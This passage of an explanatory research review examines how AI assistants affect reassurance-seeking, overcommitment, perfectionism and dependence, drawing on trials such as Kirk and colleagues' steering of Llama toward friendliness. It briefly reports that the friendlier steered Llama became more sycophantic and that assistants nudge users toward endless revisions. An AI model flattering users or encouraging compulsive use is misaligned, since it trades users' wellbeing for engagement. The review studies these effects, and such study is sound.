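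Researchers have tested therapy chatbots in randomised trials. Pan and colleagues describe a four-week trial with 41 panic patients, in which panic became significantly less severe in the group that used a scripted chatbot but not in the group that got a book. This doesn't show that the chatbot worked better than the book, because a change can be statistically significant when a slightly smaller one isn't. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) reports that, in a trial by Heinz and colleagues, symptoms fell more among people who used a generative therapy chatbot than among people on a waiting list. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* cites a review of 18 randomised trials of chatbots that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no substantial effect after three months. None of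 this shows that a general-purpose assistant can guide exposure, and a lower symptom score doesn't necessarily mean that people avoid less.

Ordinary assistants can still do some of the preparation. The psychiatric hospital Sheppard Pratt suggests that people with OCD ask an AI for a printable log of their exposures and teach it to reassure them less.

Preparation can itself become a safety behaviour. Zaboski and colleagues contrast a patient who revises a list of feared situations once with one who revises it until it feels "just right". They propose looking at how the person decides to stop. Someone using the assistant for support stops when the task is done, while someone using it for reassurance continues until they feel a certain way. By that test, a freelancer who rehearses a phone call twice and then dials is getting help, but she may never make the call if she keeps rehearsing until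 she no longer feels nervous.

### Telling help from avoidance

To tell whether an assistant is helping people or helping them avoid what they fear, it would be most useful to know whether they do the feared thing sooner than they otherwise would have and whether they ask for reassurance less often over time.

| Use of the assistant | Sign of help | Sign of avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether all is well | longer gaps before the same worry comes back | shorter gaps, with the question reworded |
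| Planning and drafting | the message goes out sooner | more drafts and a later message |
| Help with hard conversations | more of them take place, with less help each time | fewer take place, or none without the assistant |

Researchers would have to count requests for reassurance wherever people make them. Researchers who asked only the friends of the poster who switched to ChatGPT would have recorded an improvement. The switch can also go the other way, since Zaboski and colleagues expect some patients who stop asking a chatbot to go back to search engines, forums or relatives.

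The two observations can also lead to different conclusions. With an assistant's help, the freelancer might tell her client on Monday instead of Thursday, then ask eight times that evening whether she put it well. The earlier message helps the client and the project, but she may find the next one no easier to send.

Zaboski and colleagues propose a direct test of the loop using experience sampling, in which people answer short surveys during daily life. Each time participants sought reassurance, they would record what they were worried about, how distressed they were and whether they had asked a person or an AI. Researchers would then compare how long the same participant went before needing to ask again after an AI's answer and after a person's, for similar worries. Zaboski and colleagues predict a shorter gap after an AI's answer, and accept that an equal or longer gap would be evidence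 against their view.

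## Can an assistant encourage overcommitment and perfectionism?

Suppose the freelancer tells her client about the problem and promises everything in the assistant's recovery plan: the new date, the daily reports and the free extra. The client then knows the project's status, but the freelancer may have taken on more work than she can finish that week.

A friend might have told her to leave something out. Strangers seldom give that kind of advice, and at least one widely used chatbot seldom did either.

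### Advice to do more

In *People overlook subtractive solutions to mental health problems*, Barry and Adelina (2025) looked for additive advice bias, the tendency to advise doing something more rather than stopping something. In the first of their eight studies, 240 adults in the United States read four short descriptions of people with symptoms of depression or anxiety, including things they did that affected their mental health. Participants wrote down their advice. Coders counted suggestions to do something new or do more, such as taking up yoga, and suggestions to stop or do less, such as quitting smoking.

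| Setting | Sample | Average suggestions to do more | Average suggestions to do less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free advice to a stranger | 240 people | 2.80 | 0.93 |
| Free advice, new descriptions | 204 people | 1.52 | 0.45 |
| Reddit forums on anxiety and depression | 121 comments | 1.86 | 0.17 |
| Equal space for both kinds of advice | 161 people | 3.29 | 2.69 |
| Equal space, repeated | 176 people | 3.57 | 2.91 |

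For the last two rows, the researchers explained both kinds of advice and had participants practise each. Participants then saw five boxes for ideas about cutting back, followed by five for ideas about doing more. They still suggested more additions than cuts, though the gap was much smaller.

Half of the descriptions in the first study listed four activities and half listed eight, but how much a person was already doing made no difference to the advice participants gave. In another study, 190 people rated ready-made replies on seven-point scales. They rated replies that only added activities as more effective (by 0.73 points) and more feasible (by 0.59) than replies that only removed them.

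The paper reports exceptions to the bias, although the University of Bath's press release, *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025), states that it appeared in every context. When people advised a close friend, they suggested about as much cutting back as adding, and ranked cutting back as more beneficial. Their suggestions were also balanced when a stranger had harmful activities, such as gambling, but wasn't missing healthy ones, such as exercise.

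In their final study, Barry and Adelina gave GPT-4o each of 16 descriptions of people 50 times and told it to answer as an American adult. It suggested additions far more often than removals, even for people whose only problems were harmful activities. It also suggested more additions than any human participant did, so part of the imbalance may be due to how much the model writes.

Barry and Adelina think GPT-4o picked up the bias from training data that included Reddit. Training on human ratings may have strengthened it. If the people who rate replies for developers have the same tastes as the 190 raters, this training will favour replies that add things.

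Nobody in these studies had to carry out the advice. Barry says in the press release that such advice can make mental health feel like "an endless list of chores", but the paper acknowledges that the studies didn't measure burden and that additions may do more good. Someone who never leaves the house, for example, probably needs to do more. People may also treat a long list as a menu and pick one item. Counting suggestions also misses exchanges, because an evening walk counts as an addition even if it replaces an hour on the sofa. Still, three-quarters of the people who discussed a problem in the UK trial of personal advice said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, so the length of the list could matter.

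### How a tidy plan hides its cost

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. The usual explanation is that people picture each step going as intended and don't consider how long similar tasks took them before. Roger Buehler and two colleagues asked students how long they would need to finish their final-year theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went badly, and they took about 56.

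A recovery plan from an assistant is a well-written picture of the steps going as intended. The freelancer's plan has three lines, and each looks about as demanding as the others. Here is what it might cost her in one week:

| Item | Hours |
|---|---|
| Finish the remaining work by Friday | 32 |
| Check the work and correct mistakes | 8 |
| Write five progress reports and answer the client's questions | 5 |
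| Agree on the free extra and produce it | 10 |
| Work already promised to another client | 5 |
| Total | 60 |

She has 30 hours. The plan leaves out the other client, whom she never mentioned to the assistant, and the checking, which "deliver on Friday" seemed to cover. Dropping the progress reports and the free extra saves 15 hours, but the remaining 45 would still take a week and a half. If her estimates are as optimistic as the students' were, she needs about 74 hours, or nearly two and a half weeks.

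An assistant can also make this mistake easier to catch. The freelancer could tell it how many hours she has, then ask it to estimate the time for each item and add up the total. A detailed list may remind her of work she had forgotten. But the assistant's estimates are guesses about a person it doesn't know, and her own record of how long the last project took is probably a better guide. She should work out the total before she sends the plan to the client, because it's harder to cut work she has already promised.

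### Taking on more at work

A task that has become quick to start is also easy to agree to. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied this at a 200-person American technology company whose employees had broad access to generative AI. Ye told Laura Counts in an interview for the university that she had observed work there over eight months and conducted more than 40 interviews.

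Ye and Ranganathan found that AI tended to intensify employees' work, often without anyone asking them to do more. Employees took on tasks that would once have been someone else's or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work filled moments that used to be breaks. They also kept several tasks going at once, for example by running AI agents in the background during a meeting.

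People described momentum and new abilities when talking about working with AI from moment to moment, but some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off when they looked back over their work as a whole. A survey straight after each task would have produced more positive answers than one at the end of a month. Ye also fears a cycle in which extra output becomes expected and creates pressure to do still more.

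These observations come from one company, and the study was still in progress when the researchers described it. Without a comparison group, they can't tell how much busier people would have become anyway, since a technology company's growth can also make its staff feel stretched.

Studies of programmers have more reliable data because software records what they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a public target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) they completed within a year.

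The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed when the target was announced. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and then kept growing with use. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, AI use was associated with an estimated 1.46 times the output. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the exact effect is uncertain.

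Longer hours explain only a small part of the rise. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, which accounts for at most a fifth of the rise. The share of activity outside normal hours grew from 7% to 11%. Managers increased their output most, by about 86%, perhaps because AI let people who had written little code contribute more. That would fit Ye's observation that people came to see their own jobs more broadly.

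Much of the added burden fell on colleagues. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company coped mostly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and reviewers approved more of them without comment. The company's target counted completed pull requests, so it reflected the faster coding but not the strain on reviewers. If the freelancer sends her client a polished three-page update every day, she may also take more of the client's time than her own.

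AI tools seem to speed up finishing a project much less than starting one. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%. The number of projects people worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%.

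Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks, because people still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide whether it is ready. In their model, even unlimited code from AI would raise finished output by only a limited amount, because code is a poor substitute for that later effort. Across four large app marketplaces, they also found more new apps overall but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months.

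Someone who judges how much they can take on by how fast the first part goes will therefore tend to promise too much. The freelancer may have a convincing outline for a new job in ten minutes, but the interviews, corrections and invoices take as long as ever. The data don't show that the developers overcommitted in this way. Some of the extra changes may have improved the software's quality, which the researchers could measure only indirectly, and many projects never need a formal release.

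People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. A field study by Becker and others, cited by He and colleagues, found that experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and have improved a great deal since, but anyone who plans next month's work around how fast they feel could make the same error.

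None of these output counts measures overcommitment. A developer may complete twice as many pull requests without working longer hours, or complete no more than before and lose sleep over the four projects she has agreed to. To measure overcommitment, researchers would have to compare what people promise with the time they have, and record missed deadlines, lost sleep and cancelled plans. Working hours are relevant but not enough on their own. The trial in which people gave up assistants for two weeks found no detectable effect on working time.

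### How perfectionism keeps itself going

Users can spend the time an assistant saves on taking on more commitments or polishing their work further. Wanting to do something well is not a problem in itself. *Associations between test anxiety and academic achievement in distance education* distinguishes perfectionistic strivings from perfectionistic concerns. Strivings involve aiming high and may be helpful. Studies have consistently linked concerns, which include self-doubt and harsh judgement of one's own work, to anxiety and other mental health problems.

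In 2002, the psychologists Roz Shafran and Zafra Cooper and the psychiatrist Christopher Fairburn proposed an influential model of how perfectionism persists even when it does a person harm. Applied to the freelancer's message to her client, it runs like this:

1. Her opinion of herself depends on meeting a demanding standard.
2. She turns the standard into a rigid rule, such as "the client must find nothing to criticise".
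3. She checks the message against the rule and notices flaws more readily than strengths.
4. If it falls short, she blames herself and tries harder. If it passes, she decides that the standard was too easy and raises it.

A perfectionist starts over whether she succeeds or fails. Fear of falling short can also lead people to put off a task, as *Exploring the Dimensions of Perfectionism in Adolescence* reports among students.

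Therapists try to reduce perfectionism by having people make small mistakes on purpose and loosen the rules they set themselves. According to *Maladaptive perfectionism and experiential avoidance as transdiagnostic pathways*, studies have linked such treatment to fewer symptoms of social anxiety and eating disorders. A patient might send an email with a clumsy sentence in it to see whether anyone minds. She can't find that out if an assistant fixes every clumsy sentence before she sends it.

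### When another draft costs almost nothing

An assistant could lengthen this cycle without making anyone more of a perfectionist. Suppose each revision of the freelancer's message is worth half as much as the one before: 10 points, then 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625. Each revision also takes time and effort, measured in the same points, and a sensible writer continues as long as the next revision is worth more points than it takes.

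When she has to rewrite everything herself, each revision takes 4 points' worth of effort. The first two are worth making, but the third would add only 2.5 points, so she stops after two. With an assistant, each revision takes 1 point's worth of effort. The third and fourth are now worth making too, but the fifth would add only 0.625 points, so she stops after four. Her net gain rises from 7 points to 14.75.

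Now suppose she always feels that the next revision is worth at least 3, even when it is worth less. *Adaptive and Maladaptive Perfectionism in Relation to Orthorexic Behaviors* describes people who are not satisfied with an adequate result and often feel they could have done better, and the 3 points stand for that feeling. She still stops after two revisions at the old cost of 4, like the sensible writer, but at the new cost of 1 the next revision always seems worth making, so she never stops.

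| Revisions made | Total real value | Net gain at a cost of 4 each | Net gain at a cost of 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 2.75 | 14.75 |
| 12 | about 20 | about −28 | about 8 |
| 20 | about 20 | about −60 | about 0 |

After 12 easy revisions with the assistant, she is still slightly better off than she was after two laborious ones without it. After 13, she has lost that advantage, and after 20, she has lost the whole gain from revising. If something such as a deadline forces her to stop early, even she benefits from the assistant.

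Her standards are the same throughout. Before she had an assistant, when revising took more effort, she behaved just like the sensible writer, and nobody watching would have had reason to think she had a problem. A perfectionism questionnaire might find no change after she started using the assistant, even if she now spent three evenings on an email.

The gains from real revisions don't shrink so neatly. Some revisions make the text worse, and reading each new draft always takes time, even if writing it doesn't. Tiredness and boredom stop many people from continuing. But some ChatGPT users have complained that its replies end by offering to do more. An offer to make the message a little warmer implies that it isn't warm enough yet, which could help keep her estimate of the next revision at 3.

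### Do perfectionists rely on AI more?

Direct evidence on perfectionism and AI is scarce and comes mostly from surveys of students. Zhong, Luo and Lyu (2024), in *How Do Personal Attributes Shape AI Dependency in Chinese Higher Education Context?*, surveyed 958 university students in June 2024, all of whom used ChatGPT for academic work. Six questions measured self-critical perfectionism, including worry about mistakes. Six others measured dependence on ChatGPT, such as whether students had tried and failed to use it less for assignments.

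More self-critical students tended to report more dependence on ChatGPT. The researchers attribute this to perfectionism, which they say leaves students feeling less competent, less free and less connected to others. In their account, these students then become anxious, irritable or hopeless about their studies, expect more from ChatGPT and come to depend on it.

The chain is plausible, but Zhong and colleagues took the order of its steps from theory and surveyed the students only once. A single survey can show only that the answers fit that order, and another order might fit just as well. Students who hand much of their work to ChatGPT might come to doubt their own ability and judge themselves more harshly, or a demanding course might make students both more self-critical and more reliant on help. People who tend to agree with gloomy statements about themselves will also score high on both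 scales.

A later rise in students' perfectionism wouldn't be enough to implicate AI either. *Measuring the origins of perfectionism with the Roots questionnaire in university students* notes that perfectionism has been increasing for decades, much longer than ChatGPT has existed. Researchers would have to measure the same people's perfectionism and AI use several times and see which tends to change first. Even then, something else could cause both. An experiment that randomly assigned limits on how many revisions people could request would test the mechanism more directly.

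The dependence scores are hard to interpret. *Differentiation under pressure*, a paper on graduate students, notes that a high score can reflect efficient use of AI or an attempt to relieve anxiety. Students also rely on AI for different things. *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* describes some who gradually move from having AI polish their text to having it write whole paragraphs. A student who has stopped caring about an essay and one who is polishing its opening for the twentieth time might both say they rely on ChatGPT more and more. Only the second resembles the perfectionist in the revision example, and Zhong and colleagues' questions about assignments don't distinguish between them.

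### Starting from a rough draft

An assistant might also help a perfectionist. If she can't begin because she thinks her first sentence has to be good, an assistant's draft gives her something to change. She didn't write it, so its faults may hurt her self-worth less. Language models helped the novices in the laboratory trial begin their tasks, but the trial didn't specifically recruit perfectionists.

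An assistant's first draft usually reads like a finished text, and a perfectionist may take it as the new minimum standard for her writing. Her own plain sentences will then look worse beside it. She could instead ask for a rough version, such as five points in no particular order, and write the message from those.

Before she sees the first draft, she could also decide how many revisions to allow. In the invented example, a limit of four would give her the full 14.75 points, about twice what she gained when revisions were harder to get, and she could stop without feeling satisfied. Sending the fourth revision while it still feels unfinished would give her some of the practice with imperfection that therapists recommend.

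## Do people become dependent on assistants over weeks and months?

Suppose that six months after the late project, the freelancer consults an assistant about nearly every email she sends. A friend might call her dependent on it, and could mean any of four things:

- Heavy use. She uses it many times a day, or for hours at a stretch.
- Practical reliance. It does things she used to do herself, and she would find them slow or difficult without it.
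- Emotional attachment. She feels close to it and would be sad to lose it.
- Impaired control. She tries to use it less and can't, or carries on although it is harming her.

People are dependent on an assistant if they keep using it and find it hard to cut back, or if they cope worse without it. Impaired control over use always meets this definition. Practical reliance and emotional attachment meet it only when losing the assistant would leave the person worse off, for example if she stopped answering clients whenever ChatGPT was down. Heavy use alone isn't dependence, since an accountant may have a spreadsheet open all day without it being a problem.

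### What the questionnaires capture

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, compared several dependence questionnaires with people's own sense of whether they were dependent. Many such scales borrow from research on addiction, and some psychologists object that this makes ordinary habits look like disorders. The scales also measure different things:

| Measure | What a typical item is about | What it mainly captures |
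|---|---|---|
| Records of minutes or messages | no questions needed | heavy use |
| AI Dependence Scale | relying too much on chatbots; feeling uneasy without them | practical reliance, mixed with distress |
| Affective Dependence Scale | always needing a chatbot to be available | emotional attachment |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | becoming fully absorbed while using it | absorption, which is closer to impaired control than the rest |

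The 290 participants lived in the United States, were 18 to 25 years old and used chatbots at least once a week. They described in their own words what it means to depend on a chatbot, then said whether they felt dependent themselves. Seventy-four agreed at least somewhat that they did.

Yet those 74 people disagreed, on average, with the statements on the dependence scales. Their median answer on whether they relied too much on chatbots was 2 out of 4, compared with 1 for everyone else. The median answer on whether they were emotionally dependent was 1 out of 5 in both groups. Absorption was an exception, with a median of 3 out of 4 among those who felt dependent and 1 among the others.

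People who felt more dependent also tended to agree more with the scales' statements, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. So the scales put people in roughly the right order, but most people who call themselves dependent score low on them. Either the scales fail to measure something, or young adults use "dependent" to mean something milder than the scales' designers did.

Milton and colleagues favour the first explanation. Their participants associated dependence with turning to a chatbot constantly and for everything, using it to save effort, and handing over their learning, decisions or feelings to it. One felt unable to make a decision without talking to a chatbot first. Another barely read the questions on assignments and had a chatbot complete the whole thing. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for anything like companionship, so the rest would score low on a scale of emotional attachment.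 Many feared that their skills were fading, but the study didn't test their skills.

Those who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. The first group's use had also grown more over time. The team found no difference between the groups in session length or in how long they had been using chatbots. But it counted only differences that were large (*d* above 0.7) and remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, so a weaker link with session length could have gone unreported. Some participants may also have called themselves dependent only because they used chatbots often.

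### A four-week trial with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that used the scales for both affective dependence and problematic use. Participants received special ChatGPT accounts and were asked to use them for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Several OpenAI employees co-wrote the paper.

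The trial had a 3×3 design. Chance decided which of three forms of ChatGPT each participant got:

- text only;
- a voice with a neutral, professional manner;
- a voice with a more engaging personality than ChatGPT's usual one.

Participants were also randomly assigned a type of conversation. Some got a personal topic each day, such as a treasured memory, some got a practical one, such as how to budget, and the rest chose their own. This made nine groups, and about 109 people in each finished the study. Everyone could use the account as much as they liked beyond the daily five minutes.

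The researchers measured loneliness, contact with friends and family, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In the current version of the paper, they report that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Whichever group they were in, participants who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, had less contact with other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use.

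The trial found no significant effect, but it could have missed a small one. By a rough calculation, comparing two forms of ChatGPT with about 327 people each would usually detect a difference of *d* = 0.2, but would miss a difference half that size more often than not. The trial gives fairly good evidence that an engaging voice doesn't make the average person much more dependent within a month. It gives less evidence about a slight change that builds up over years.

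In the abstract of their first version, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues instead emphasized that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank with heavy use. They based this on a comparison of people who had used the chatbot for the same length of time, which can produce an apparent difference between voice and text even when there is no real one.

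Suppose half the participants are lonely, and lonely people talk to the chatbot for five minutes a day longer than others. Suppose also that voice makes everyone talk for five minutes a day longer than text does, but that neither voice nor text affects loneliness.

| Daily use | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Other people | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

Among people in this example who talk for ten minutes a day, all the text users are lonely and none of the voice users are, so voice appears to cure loneliness. Random assignment made the full groups alike, but comparing only people who talked for the same amount of time undoes that. Adjusting for initial loneliness reduces the problem, but only as far as a questionnaire can capture why some people talk for longer. In the real trial, the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the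 engaging voice with no set topic, so the condition may well have influenced how much people talked.

### Why heavy users may have fared worse

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is only a correlation, because nobody assigned participants to use ChatGPT for a long time. Heavy use may have harmed people, or people whose lives were going badly may have turned to ChatGPT more.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper to the trial, gives some evidence that low social contact came before heavier use. Participants who began with less social contact later used the chatbot slightly more, but the correlation (−0.09) is too weak to explain much. The link between heavy use and a fall in social contact was stronger (−0.22), and it remained when the researchers took people's starting scores into account. Even so,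 differences in use corresponded to only about 5% of the variation in how people's social contact changed.

Starting scores can't account for events during the trial. Suppose the freelancer's biggest client leaves in the second week. She sees fewer friends because she is embarrassed and short of money, and she talks to ChatGPT every evening about finding work. By the fourth week she is a heavy user and lonelier than before, and no one could have predicted this from her answers on the first day.

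According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Fang said the team was wary of readers concluding that more use will necessarily have bad consequences. She also pointed out that the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. Participants on average were less lonely and had less contact with other people after four weeks, but without such a group, the trial can't show that ChatGPT caused either change.

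Two features of the study could hide some dependence. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so anything that developed in the first few days counts as part of the starting point. Also, only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. If people who disliked the chatbot or worried about their use dropped out early, the remaining sample would give a distorted picture.

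Participants who started with high dependence scores tended to finish with lower ones, and Phang and colleagues found the same pattern for all four outcomes. The drop may reflect regression to the mean rather than any benefit from ChatGPT. People who score unusually high once tend to score closer to the average the next time, partly because chance raised their first score.

### What ChatGPT's records add

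OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presents the trial and Phang and colleagues' study of everyday use. That study covered more than three million ChatGPT conversations. No person read them; language models searched them for emotional signals, such as a user seeking support or the assistant calling the user by a pet name.

The researchers paid particular attention to heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, those who had ranked among its 1,000 most active users on at least one day. Even among about 6,000 of these heavy users, most signals appeared rarely or never in a typical person's conversations. They appeared regularly in the most emotional tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. An average over all users would barely reflect what happens to this group.

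Most of the people the team could follow over time showed steady or falling rates of emotional signals, while a small group showed rising rates. This is some evidence against the idea that heavy users generally come to treat ChatGPT as a confidant. But the records don't show why the rates rose, since someone who begins to seek comfort from ChatGPT may have grown attached to it or may have had a death in the family.

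The team also received 4,076 replies to a short pop-up survey in ChatGPT. Only a minority called ChatGPT a friend or found it more comfortable than talking face to face, though heavy users did so slightly more often than a random sample of voice users. Those who considered it a friend also had more emotional conversations, which suggests that the automated labels have some validity. Participation was voluntary, and the survey appeared only on the website, while voice mode had started on phones.

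Comparing the platform's records with the trial helps show how much of the difference between voice and text users comes from choice rather than from voice itself. On the platform, most emotional signals were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. When the trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice users did not show clearly more of these signals. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

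### Liking and wanting

People could keep returning to an assistant without it making them happier. Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but not always. Someone may reach for her phone every few minutes while enjoying it less than she did a year ago. In severe addiction, people keep pursuing a drug that brings little pleasure and does them serious harm.

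Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether liking and wanting diverge when an AI behaves like a friend. This behaviour, which they call relationship-seeking, includes joking, expressing simulated emotions, claiming to have had personal experiences, confiding in the user and showing a personal interest in them.

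The researchers wanted to vary this behaviour in exact doses, much as a drug trial varies milligrams. They used Llama 3.1, a model from Meta whose inner workings anyone can modify, and proceeded as follows:

1. They collected about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a distant, businesslike reply to the same message.
2. As Llama processes a message, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Training found one further list, the steering vector. Adding it to the activations at a middle layer made the friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely.
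3. Before adding the vector, the team multiplied it by a chosen dose, written λ (lambda):

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The trial varied Llama's friendliness by setting λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. People got ordinary Llama at 0, the friendliest version at 1 and the coldest at −1.

Written instructions would have been simpler than the vector, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a change of manner, models given only instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale, while Llama with a strong dose of the vector shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived friendliness rose steadily with the dose, and the text stayed coherent.

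Two trials included 3,534 UK adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people were asked to talk to one version of Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a dose, a topic (their emotional lives or UK politics), and a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. People were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are weaker than comparisons within each.

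After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. About half of this change came from people finding the friendly versions less engaging over time, and half from people finding the cold ones more engaging. The friendly versions were never noticeably more helpful. Developers who compare replies after a single exchange would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly assistant a month later.

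Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by asking people each week how sad they were that their conversations had finished. This "separation distress" averaged about 6 points higher out of 100 with the friendly versions. It rose in every group, by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with friendlier versions. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood. By the end, those with a friendly version were also more inclined, by about 6 points, to seek companionship from AI in future.

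Moderate friendliness, at a dose of 0.5, appealed to people most and produced the most attachment, while the friendliest version put some people off. The team scored 100 models and found that the typical 2025 model behaved like Llama at a dose of 0.28. Commercial assistants may be fairly near the dose with the strongest effect, though another language model did the scoring.

### How strong is the case for dependence?

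The rise in separation distress came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. This may have been ordinary sadness about a pleasant routine ending rather than craving. Participants were paid to talk to Llama on a fixed schedule, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone would have struggled to cut down. It measured emotional attachment and some practical reliance, but not impaired control.

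To test attachment through behaviour, the trial ended by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. They were about twice as likely to do so after a month as participants in the other trial were after one session. But friendly and cold versions got similar numbers of goodbyes on average, so the task isn't clear evidence that friendliness creates attachment.

When Kirk and colleagues looked at individual participants, they found that 23% wanted the AI more over the month while liking it less, a pattern they describe as a sign of dependency formation. But wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both (0.68 × 0.41). The actual figure is lower, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together.

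The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern of wanting without liking. The figure was one in 11 when the friendly version also discussed emotional topics and the cold one discussed politics. Friendliness seems to have pushed a few people towards this pattern, but not most.

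Using a friendly version for four weeks had no detectable benefit for people's health compared with using a cold one. On a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations (uncertainty range −0.05 to 0.05). A combined score for loneliness and social connection showed no clear difference either (0.04, range −0.02 to 0.10). Friendly versions put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this effect also faded over the month.

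People who discussed their emotional lives ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). People who had only one session ended up about level with the emotional group and slightly behind the political group. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. The paper's summary, that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit, fits the emotional conversations better than the political ones.

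In separate tests, Llama became much more sycophantic as it was made friendlier, so participants with a friendly version probably heard more agreement as well as more warmth. The three-week trial of an agreeable assistant also found no difference in mood, so neither trial suggests that a more pleasant manner makes people feel better for long. It is unclear how far either result applies to today's much more capable assistants.

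### Following people for longer

A month may be too short for dependence to develop or for its harms to appear. The longest studies are of people who use chatbots for company, so they are useful here mainly for suggesting how slowly such effects may emerge. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. According to Hedrih's summary, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and using chatbots for company seemed to make them lonelier over time.

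A study that follows the same people for a year still has the weakness of Fang and colleagues' finding about heavy use, because something else in a person's life could cause both the chatbot use and the loneliness. For example, a divorce could lead someone to seek company from a chatbot in March and leave her lonelier by September, even if the chatbot had no effect.

Randomised trials of companionship are shorter. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues assigned 296 first-term university students to spend two weeks messaging a supportive chatbot, messaging another new student, or writing brief journal entries. Messaging the chatbot did not bring the benefits that messaging a fellow student did. In a smaller trial by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, three weeks of daily chats with a companion chatbot had no significant overall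 effect on people's social lives.

The findings on loneliness differ, but they concern different questions. Loneliness fell over the month in Fang and colleagues' trial, with no comparison group for that change. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in loneliness between people who used friendly and cold versions of Llama, but everyone in their main trial used an AI. In the year-long study, loneliness grew among people who chose to seek company from chatbots, perhaps because they had little elsewhere.

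The randomised results are more consistent with each other. Using a particular kind of chatbot for a few minutes a day has little effect on the average person's loneliness after a few weeks, and a friendly manner makes people somewhat more attached to the chatbot. These results conflict mainly with the evidence on people who choose to use chatbots a great deal. That evidence is mostly correlational, apart from the experiment in which people gave up assistants for two weeks and became slightly less lonely. Loneliness and heavy use may each increase the other, and a study that finds an effect in one direction doesn't rule out an effect in the other.

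### How many people are affected

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be 1.5 million people out of a billion users. In Milton and colleagues' sample, by contrast, about 26% felt dependent.

Most of that difference comes from what each figure counts. OpenAI looked for emotional attachment in what people wrote, so it would probably miss the freelancer who can no longer answer an email alone, because her conversations would look like ordinary work. Milton and colleagues surveyed young, regular users who had volunteered for a study about chatbots, and counted anyone who felt dependent for any reason. Neither figure estimates how many people try to use an assistant less and fail.

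Many more people turn to AI for emotional reasons than become strongly attached to it. Before Kirk and colleagues' main trial, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% said they did so daily. Most of these people had used general-purpose assistants, not companion apps.

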